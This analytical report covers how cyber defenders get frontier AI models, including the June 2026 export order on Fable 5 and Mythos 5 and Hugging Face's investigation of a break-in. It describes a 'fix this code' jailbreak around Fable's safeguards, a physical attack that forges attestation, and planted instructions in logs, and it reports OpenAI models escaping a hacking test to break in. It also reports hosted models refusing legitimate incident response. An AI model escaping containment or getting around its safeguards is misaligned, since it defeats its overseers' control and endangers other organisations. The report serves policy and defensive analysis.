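Google Distributed Cloud lets customers run Gemini where their data is held. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies and, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*, needs no connection to an external network. The connected version runs on the customer's own hardware, while Google manages the software remotely. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped version on 27 August 2025. Gemini entered public preview on the connected version a week later, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025).

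For the connected version, Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* specifies a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors (GPUs). The server weighs 113 kilograms and draws up to 11 kilowatts. The customer buys that exact configuration, runs a validation program and sends Google the results, and then a Google technician installs the software. The parts list includes a support option that lets the customer keep failed disks, so the data on them stays in the building.

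The server also needs a fast internet connection and permission to contact Google for management and model downloads. The permitted connections also include a "recitation check service". Recitation usually means that a model repeats passages from its training data, so the service may need to receive some of the model's answer. Google's requirements don't describe what the server sends, so a firm with export-controlled code should ask Google or choose the air-gapped version.

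Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* promises a "single, predictable per-server license" but gives no price. Running the server at full power all year would use about 96,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost roughly $9,600 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, excluding cooling. Buying the server would cost much more. Servers with eight GPUs of this class typically sold for several hundred thousand dollars in 2025, about as much as a small defence supplier may spend on meeting the Pentagon's security rules. A government agency can share such a server among many teams, but at a firm that scans its code once a month it would be idle most of the time.

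The air-gapped version also comes as a single server. *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a Google-certified Dell machine with eight Nvidia GPUs and confidential computing. Cirrascale, a cloud company that specialises in AI hardware, sells the machine and offers both versions. Google said in 2025 that its air-gapped cloud was authorised for US Secret and Top Secret work.

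Most of the known buyers are large. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* names three Singaporean government agencies (the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, GovTech, and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency), the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, and Liquid C2. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) reports that Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's technology services company, uses Gemini on GDC to predict machine failures and check quality in manufacturing.

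It is harder to tell how current the model is, because Sambi wrote in April that customers could run "the latest Gemini Flash models", Google's faster and cheaper line, but gave no version numbers. In the public cloud, Google's flaw-finding tool, CodeMender, gained support for Gemini 4 Neon on 23 November, five days after the model's release, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Sambi mentions coding agents for GDC but not CodeMender. Without it, a buyer has to build its own system for finding, testing and repairing flaws, and probably needs engineers who have done so before.

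### Checking a machine before sending it code

Before sending code to a machine that uses confidential computing, the customer checks it through *remote attestation*. When the machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads into protected memory, and the GPU does the same for its own internal software. The customer sends a random number so that nobody can replay an old report. The machine returns signed reports containing the fingerprints, the random number, and a public encryption key created inside the protected memory. Chip makers such as Intel and Nvidia certify the signing keys.

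The customer then verifies the signatures, checks that the chips have current security updates, and compares the fingerprints with the expected values. If all three checks pass, the customer encrypts its code with the public key from the report. Only the software in the protected area can decrypt the code. The processor encrypts the code again before passing it to the GPU, because an administrator could otherwise read it on the way.

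The extra encryption seems to slow models only slightly. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran language models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on Nvidia H100 GPUs with the protection on and off. It slowed the models by less than 7% for most typical requests, and by almost nothing for larger models and longer texts. Nearly all of the delay came from moving data between the CPU and the GPU. A code scan usually gives a large model a lot to read, so the slowdown should be small. However, the largest models run on many GPUs that constantly exchange data, which these tests don't capture. Some of the researchers worked at Phala, which sells confidential computing.

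Attestation shows which software is running but not whether that software is safe. If the provider's program copies every prompt to a log, its fingerprint will still match the value the provider gave the customer. The customer therefore needs to inspect the program or rely on an auditor who has. The customer also has to trust the chip makers, whose mistakes or stolen keys could make a false attestation report look genuine.

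Someone with physical access to a server may be able to get around the protection. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's memory and its motherboard, recovered keys that Intel's system uses for attestation, and forged proof that a program was running on a protected Nvidia GPU. Intel and AMD say their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. A cloud company's ordinary remote administrator couldn't carry out this attack, but a technician with access to the server room might.

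Such an attack threatens the customer's code in a cloud, because the cloud company has the machine, but it threatens Google's model when a Gemini server is in the customer's building. Google requires the customer to get an Intel attestation key and give it to Google, and the server contacts a Google attestation service. These checks seem meant largely to assure Google that its model is running in a genuine protected area. The customer is protected mainly by keeping the server in its own locked premises.

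AWS also lists attestation, based on its own Nitro hardware, among GovCloud's protections. It presents attestation as a feature of the platform, not as a test that the customer runs before each request. Since Amazon designs the hardware and operates the service, this protects a customer mainly against a dishonest Amazon employee and much less against Amazon as a company.

### Why developers hesitate to hand over their weights

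In 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run on their own premises, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI offered nothing similar for their latest models. One likely reason is the risk that someone steals the model's weights. The eight GPUs in Google's connected server have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, so a model that runs in that memory would fit on one of the server's 15-terabyte disks. A thief who copied the weights could train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer couldn't recall the copy.

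The developer can also no longer see how customers use the model. A disconnected server sends none of the records that Anthropic, for example, requires for its strongest models. If a criminal gained control of such a server, Google wouldn't see the misuse and couldn't suspend the account.

Suppliers have better protections against theft than against misuse. Google encloses the model in a confidential virtual machine and sends its own technician to install it. The full headline of the article on Cirrascale's server says that Gemini will "vanish when you pull the plug", which would fit a design that keeps the decrypted weights only in temporary memory. Anthropic and OpenAI let large cloud companies guard their weights in government data centres. OpenAI does this even in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, where OpenAI's staff presumably can't monitor requests.

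A supplier can do little to prevent misuse on a disconnected machine except choose its customers carefully. That is easy when the customer is a government agency. But Anthropic is unlikely to install Mythos at hundreds of small companies, because a stolen or unmonitored copy could be used to find and exploit flaws.

### Processing in one country

A cheaper and weaker option is to keep an ordinary hosted service within one country. OpenAI charges 10% extra for this on eligible models released since 5 March 2026. Customers can choose US processing for a single request by sending it to a different address. Some models available this way, including GPT-6 Astra, are newer than those in the government cloud announcements.

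OpenAI offers ten regions, but the model runs locally only in the US, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. In the other seven, including the UK, Canada and Japan, OpenAI stores data locally but may process it elsewhere. A British hospital that selects the UK region therefore can't assume its text stays in the UK. The European region covers the whole European Economic Area and Switzerland, so it doesn't help a customer whose data must stay in Germany. For every region except the US, OpenAI must also approve the customer for reduced or zero data retention.

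OpenAI excludes usage statistics, billing details, support requests and the templates that tell a model how to structure its answer from its regional data limits, so these may leave the region. A defender who names an internal system in such a template may send that name abroad.

Developers can also pick the wrong region by accident. On Amazon's ordinary cloud, Fable 5.1 has a US setting and a global one, and the sample code in AWS's release post uses the global setting. An engineer who copied that code to work on export-controlled firmware could have the request processed outside the US.

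Regional processing controls where the model runs, but foreign staff might still be able to read the text. AWS describes an aerospace and defence company that nevertheless concluded that Amazon's ordinary US regions could support its ITAR work, including AI, if it configured them properly. This was the company's own reading of the rules, and a 40-person supplier may not have lawyers who can make the same judgement.

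### What smaller organisations can get

Small organisations can use a government cloud without buying hardware. AWS says GovCloud is for government agencies, contractors and organisations with ITAR-controlled data, and that customers must be US citizens or US entities. The radar firm should qualify, and it wouldn't have to manage servers to use Bedrock. A GovCloud account would let it use current models on firmware that it can't send to an ordinary AI service.

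It is less clear whether the firm can use Mythos. Anthropic says the November offer is for verified US "public sector" teams. Booz Allen took part in an earlier programme as a contractor, but it has thousands of government clients and a large security business, so its admission is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a small component supplier. If Anthropic turns the radar firm down, the firm can still use the general models in GovCloud for ordinary code review and a self-hosted model for requests that the general models refuse.

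Under an October agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, Anthropic gives federal, state, local and tribal governments a 40% discount with no minimum spend. A city-owned water utility may qualify for the discount as part of local government, but a privately owned electricity company probably doesn't, even if it has the same equipment and faces the same attackers. About 500 government organisations in the US use Claude, though Anthropic doesn't report security work separately from office work.

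Many utilities also need people who know how to use the model. Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program therefore provides on-site engineers as well as models to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks (Anthropic, 2026). On-site help suits a small utility far better than a discount does, but it is expensive, and an AI company can't send engineers to each of the tens of thousands of American water systems.

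Hospitals usually don't need a government cloud, because US health privacy law lets them share patient data with a provider under a suitable contract. OpenAI offers such a contract, and two of its retention arrangements allow patient data in eligible functions even when OpenAI keeps records. Live web search isn't covered. A small hospital is more likely to lack someone who can configure these settings and act on the findings than to lack a lawful service.

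Suppliers outside the US have fewer choices. The Norwegian company that wrote the radar's driver probably can't open a GovCloud account of its own. It can ask OpenAI to process its code within the European region, if Norwegian export law and its customers' contracts allow that. If the law or a contract requires the code to stay in Norway, the company would have to buy a Gemini server or run an open-weight model. A small company is far more likely to run the open-weight model because of the server's price.

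## The June 2026 US order barring foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Export law usually limits what code a defender may send to a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export law to the models themselves, ordering Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that evening. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

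### Three days from release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable, released to the public on 9 June, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer, and only a small group of trusted security partners received it. Anyone who got around Fable's safeguards could therefore gain some of the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

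On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House about such a bypass, or *jailbreak*, according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the company was answering a government request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

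A senior White House official said the administration then begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. But people close to Anthropic said the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. Both sides say Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by phone that day that the bypass was minor. Officials add that he asked for more time and would not commit to withdrawing Fable.

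The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order didn't forbid Americans to use the models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An American company's account may serve foreign engineers, whom the order covered. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many firms build models into internal tools and automated agents, so a foreign employee may use a model without logging in to it. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties for violating the order, so it had little reason to risk a partial block.

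Privacy guarantees could not have restored access, because the department was worried about what users could get from the model. Zero data retention, customer-held logs and confidential computing only limit who can read the customer's text. Even a bank with no remaining concerns about exposing its code would have lost access to Fable along with everyone else.

Proof of nationality would have been more useful, because Anthropic could in principle have kept serving a customer that admitted only US citizens and permanent residents. AWS GovCloud comes close to meeting that condition, but a US company with an account there would still have had to stop its own foreign staff from accessing the model.

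Stronger privacy might even have weakened Anthropic's case, because its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) cited the company's 30-day retention rule as one of its defences against jailbreaks.

### Is using a model an export?

The department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the export regulations let it require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

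The second power fits the order poorly, because it concerns certain countries and the order covered foreigners from every country, including US allies. A more basic problem is that people who use Fable never receive the model, but only send text to a server and get text back. The department had said in its own advisory opinions on cloud computing that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had it.

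Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible reply that access alone might transfer the technology. Someone could ask a model a huge number of questions and train a new one on the answers, a practice called *distillation*. The essay finds this reply unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct their source code.

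Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which three other House members from both parties signed, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 act. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters don't need the interagency review that licence applications get. His answer was only partial, because the members had asked about the process for declaring a technology subject to control.

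### The government's case

Officials could point to Anthropic's own warnings. The company had held Mythos back since April because of its hacking ability, and White House officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of Anthropic's technology to those of a nuclear bomb. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release of Mythos-level capabilities would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Fable came out a week later. Anthropic maintained that it wasn't releasing the dangerous capabilities, because Fable's safeguards withheld them. But an official who had read the 2 June statement and then heard of a bypass two days after the launch had good reason to worry.

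The administration also sought a second opinion from the National Security Agency, which replied that Fable's guardrails could be stripped away, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). That finding is much broader than the narrow bypass Anthropic described. Kessler later told the House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models didn't trigger the same action because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set.

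Concern about China was apparently a second motive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that, a couple of weeks before the order, the White House had threatened export controls because Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic described the organisation as a global telecoms company and said Anthropic had revoked its access without any such threat. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) notes that outsiders had already reached the restricted model in April, using information from a data breach.

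An export order makes more sense as a response to Chinese access than to a jailbreak, which an American criminal could use just as well. However, Anthropic says officials never mentioned Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* offers a simpler explanation, that export control was probably the only legal tool immediately available to officials, and that it came with a rule about foreigners.

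Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the order. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, denied that the order was connected to that dispute and said the administration wanted Fable back on sale as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem.

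### What the jailbreak could do

Anthropic showed Amazon's research to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. When Fable refused to review the code for security issues, they asked it to "fix this code" and then, in several manual steps, turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

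Moussouris argues that this is ordinary defensive work and that Anthropic can't block it without making the model worse at repairing software. But a script to test a patch may have to attack the flaw, so it may also work against anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

Anthropic tested other models on the examples from the Amazon report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

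These tests are good evidence that the examples were easy, but they don't show that the jailbreak worked only on easy examples. If "fix this code" also made Fable repair and test difficult flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, the jailbreak would have been far more valuable to an attacker. Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak gave access to the full cyber abilities of the stronger model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of such abilities. Neither side published a test of the jailbreak on hard flaws, which would have done much to settle the question.

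### The security leaders' letter

On 14 June Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, and other security experts published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* at freefable.org. It asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the order. The letter had more than 40 signatures that evening and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Signatories included Moussouris; Abhishek Arya of Google, who founded the bug-finding project OSS-Fuzz; and J. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance. They signed as individuals, not for their employers.

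The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so. Many signatories used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits every day. They wrote that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones and that the Chinese government probably had stronger private models. They argued that defenders needed the best tools to repair new and old code before their adversaries attacked it. They also asked that any future regulation rest on scientific evaluation, come from a democratic rule-making process, give companies time to fix problems, and go no further than public safety requires.

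One chief executive quoted in SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* said that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not."

There is some tension in the letter's argument. Defenders lost a lot when Fable and Mythos went offline only if the two models are much better than others, in which case an attacker who got past Fable's safeguards would also have gained more. The signatories can reply that the task in the Amazon report was easy for many models, while defenders need Mythos for harder tasks. That reply works only if the jailbreak didn't extend to those harder tasks, which officials disputed.

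The letter is more persuasive about procedure. Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the security concern, and a company can't easily fix a flaw nobody has described to it in writing.

### How the order ended

The department lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Fable remained under the order, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned on 1 July.

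By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, which the company says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which seems to conflict with the NSA's reported view.

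Anthropic made several commitments to the government:

- For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them.
- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and share its threat reports before it publishes them.
- It will set up joint research teams and supply computing power for government tests.
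- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would score low for added ability, going by Anthropic's evidence, and high for ease of discovery, at least after Moussouris published the prompt. A shared scale would have made clear what the two sides disagreed about, but it wouldn't have resolved their dispute over how far the technique reached.

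Anthropic's commitments build on an executive order of 2 June, which asks developers to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release. Compliance is voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". On 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Companies that saw a competitor lose two products in one evening will probably treat such requests as nearly compulsory.

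### Who gets Mythos

Until the June order, Anthropic largely decided who could use Mythos. Its access programme, Project Glasswing, began in April with Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same class. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic. Most are large American technology and security companies, such as Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft, and the others are the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

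By 2 June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, but each had to meet its security requirements first. It chose organisations for which losing control of their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce model, but small companies can't qualify, however much they need the help. They benefit only when a larger supplier fixes the software they use.

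Anthropic's announcement doesn't name the countries. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that early access went mainly to US partners, including government agencies and several banks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute could test the model.

Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access in early June, but the two sides still had to agree on terms, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The US order then overrode the offer, and Anthropic told ENISA it would not get access. MLex's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* reports that ENISA has since received access, following talks between Anthropic and the European Commission.

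When the order ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government on wider access for Glasswing's American and foreign partners. Security teams can also apply through Anthropic's verification programme, but the GovCloud offer it opened in November is closed to foreign agencies.

### What defenders did for 18 days

Nobody appears to have published a survey of security teams during the shutdown, so the evidence comes from a few organisations. Some Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview, which the order didn't name. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* names Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos among them, and says it wasn't clear how Anthropic decided who could keep it. OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order* adds that banks were still using the preview to look for flaws.

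Other customers could switch to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic never turned off. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that called Fable or Mythos, switch it to another model, and check that their own policies and customer contracts allowed the substitute. Few companies are likely to have depended heavily on Fable, because it had been on sale for only three days. Its safeguards also blocked much security work, so losing it had a limited effect on most defenders.

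Suppose the invented firm from earlier, with its 100 flaws, had been using Mythos 5 to scan all its code and had to fall back on an older model that found 50 flaws instead of 60. It would have missed ten more flaws until it could scan with Mythos 5 again in July. If attackers find a fifth of such flaws over a year, at a steady rate, the chance that they would find one of the ten in those 18 days is about 10%. That risk is real but modest, and much of it comes from how long the order lasted, which nobody knew on 12 June.

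The tighter safeguards stayed in place after the order ended. Anthropic acknowledges that its new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that these false flags slow down the organisations that most need help, because most of them will never qualify for Mythos.

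## Hugging Face's investigation with a self-hosted Chinese model, July 2026

In July 2026, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in. Hugging Face runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, and the records its security team needed to analyse were full of real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Supporters of open-weight models soon cited the case. It is good evidence that safeguards can block honest defenders, but weaker evidence about confidentiality, because Hugging Face had tried the hosted models first.

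### Reconstructing the attack

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing software and ran code on one of its servers. Over a weekend, the intruder stole credentials and moved through several groups of servers, reaching some internal datasets. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI (2026) later attributed the intrusion to its own models, which had broken out of a test of their hacking ability.

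Hugging Face already used a language model to sort its security alerts, and a connection between several alerts exposed the break-in. The team then ran AI agents over the whole log of more than 17,000 events to build a timeline, extract traces of the intruder that it could search for elsewhere, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face says this took hours, where such work usually takes days. That is plausible, since at one minute per event, 17,000 events would take one person about 283 hours, or a team of ten about three and a half working days. But the company compared the model with its usual way of working, not with another model, and it didn't publish how many events GLM-5.2 misread. The case therefore doesn't show whether a hosted model would have done better.

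### Why the hosted models refused

The team had first sent its requests to frontier models through commercial services. Hugging Face says the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from an attacker. This is hard to do from the text alone, because a command that steals a key looks the same in an attacker's script and in the victim's log, and an attacker can claim to be the victim.

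Even a low refusal rate can spoil this kind of work, because investigators need the whole sequence of events. Suppose a team splits 17,000 events into 170 batches of 100, and a safeguard has a 5% chance of blocking each batch (the rates here are invented). On average the team loses 8.5 batches, or 850 events, and its chance of getting every batch through is about 1 in 6,000. At a 2% blocking rate, that chance is still only 3%. The blocked batches would probably contain the clearest attack code, which the team most needs to understand.

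Hugging Face doesn't name the hosted models it tried. OpenAI had offered verified defenders fewer refusals since February, but it brought Hugging Face into that programme only after the break-in. The case therefore shows what can happen to a defender with ordinary access. A verified defender might have been refused less often.

Hugging Face pointed out that the attacker, unlike its own team, had no usage policy to obey. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it didn't know whether the attacker was using a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. The models turned out to be OpenAI's own, which OpenAI had run without the classifiers that normally block risky requests so that it could measure their full ability. The break-in therefore shows what an unrestrained model can do to a defender, but it is not an example of criminals using open-weight models.

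### What stayed inside

Hugging Face switched models because of the refusals. It called keeping the attacker's data and the credentials inside its own systems "a second benefit". If the hosted models had not refused, the team would presumably have kept sending them the log.

Some of the log may have left the company anyway, because a provider can refuse a request only after receiving it. Hugging Face's statement that no attacker data or credentials left its systems must therefore refer only to the work with GLM-5.2, unless the team had removed such data from its earlier requests. A team that wants to keep an attack log secret has to choose a local model before sending its first request.

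The credentials would soon have been useless, because Hugging Face revoked the affected ones. Other details in such a log, like the names of internal systems and the intruder's route through them, stay sensitive for longer.

A self-hosted model handled a real investigation, which is useful evidence for a bank that isn't allowed to send its logs to anyone. But Hugging Face had the hardware available and employs people who run open-weight models every day. The investigation doesn't show whether a firm with far less computing power could get useful results from a much smaller model, a question one reader raised in a comment on the disclosure.

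### A model ready before the break-in

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. A team responding to an attack has little time to choose a model and get it running.

A firm could vet a model by giving it the log of an old incident that is already understood and checking what it misses. The test should include text meant to mislead the model, because an intruder who expects an AI system to read the log can plant instructions in it. The firm should also keep the model on machines separate from its main network. Hugging Face's intruder moved between groups of servers and could have tampered with a model running on one of them, or switched it off.

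Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and that it was sharing its feedback with the providers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face has a commercial interest in wider access because its business depends on people sharing and using open models.

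### The industry letter and the Open Secure AI Alliance

On 24 July, eight days after the disclosure, a group of technology companies published a letter supporting open-weight models. Cybersecurity Dive counted 76 signatories at first. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 235 by 2 August. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign and that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. Anthropic did not sign.

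In the text published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories argue that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Fable 5's shutdown in June was one such failure, although customers could switch to other hosted models. Hugging Face's experience supports the argument better, because the company reported refusals from more than one provider. Switching providers doesn't help if they all block the same kinds of text.

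Willison reads the letter as an attempt to discourage the US government from restricting open-weight models on safety grounds. Such restrictions were a reasonable worry after what had happened to Fable. Security was one of several arguments the signatories made, along with competition and American leadership in AI.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, launched on 27 July, is more directly about security. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* uses the Hugging Face case as its main example and asks governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It states that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion and contain it. Hugging Face's own account credits the model with the analysis, and lists closing the flaws, rebuilding servers and replacing credentials as separate work. NVIDIA also doesn't mention that the model was Chinese, or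 that Hugging Face said the case is not an argument against safeguards.

Many members would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells the processors that run them, and Dell, HPE and Lenovo sell the servers. Security companies such as CrowdStrike could build products on the models without depending on a single AI developer. SpaceXAI plans to release the weights of its Grok models. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but the members cite only one incident as evidence, and their number adds little to it.

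The alliance started with 37 companies, and NVIDIA's list has since grown to more than 120. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. noze's *Open Secure AI Alliance* notes that none of the three had explained its absence, and that the launch announcement included no detailed governance structure or joint roadmap. Members contribute existing tools, such as Microsoft's MDASH, in which several AI agents look for flaws and debate whether each one is real. A defender could use such tools even if the alliance achieves nothing.

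### What Fable 5.1 does without verification

Providers have responded in part by narrowing what their safeguards block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes a two-stage check on requests to Fable. A small detector reads the model's internal activity and flags anything related to hacking. A second model then helps decide whether to block the conversation.

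Anthropic adjusted this system so that it interferes less with incident response and other defensive work. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, but still more than the less capable Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic says it left a wider safety margin because Fable is better at hacking, and it accepts that this will block some harmless work.

Any customer may now use Fable 5.1 to find flaws in source code. It still blocks requests to find flaws in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version while defenders usually have the source. It also won't build exploits. Kelly, on the software vendor Waxell's blog, quotes Anthropic's estimate that Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer interruptions per session than with Fable 5's earlier safeguards. That average covers all kinds of programming, so it is a poor guide to work on attack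 logs.

The radar firm can therefore ask Fable 5.1 in GovCloud for a list of suspected flaws in its firmware, but it may have to confirm them another way. Without a working exploit, its engineers will spend more time on suspected flaws that are not real. The firm also cannot use Fable 5.1 to search the compiled version of its power-supply firmware, which export law lets it share more freely than the source code.

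### Programmes for verified defenders

For riskier work, Anthropic and OpenAI check who the user is as well as the text of each request. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels. OpenAI's programme is called Trusted Access for Cyber. Its entries in the table come from *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), which was published in May and predates OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model.

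| Level | Work it permits | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Testing firms and in-house teams |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations that Anthropic reviews with the US government |
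| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Malware analysis, confirming patches, analysing compiled programs | Verified defenders |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised break-in tests | A limited group, starting with defenders of critical infrastructure |

OpenAI illustrates the differences with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for it, while the version for verified defenders wrote one and documented it. That version refused to try the exploit on a live website, which GPT-5.5-Cyber would do. OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber isn't meant to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, so the main benefit to its users is that it refuses fewer requests.

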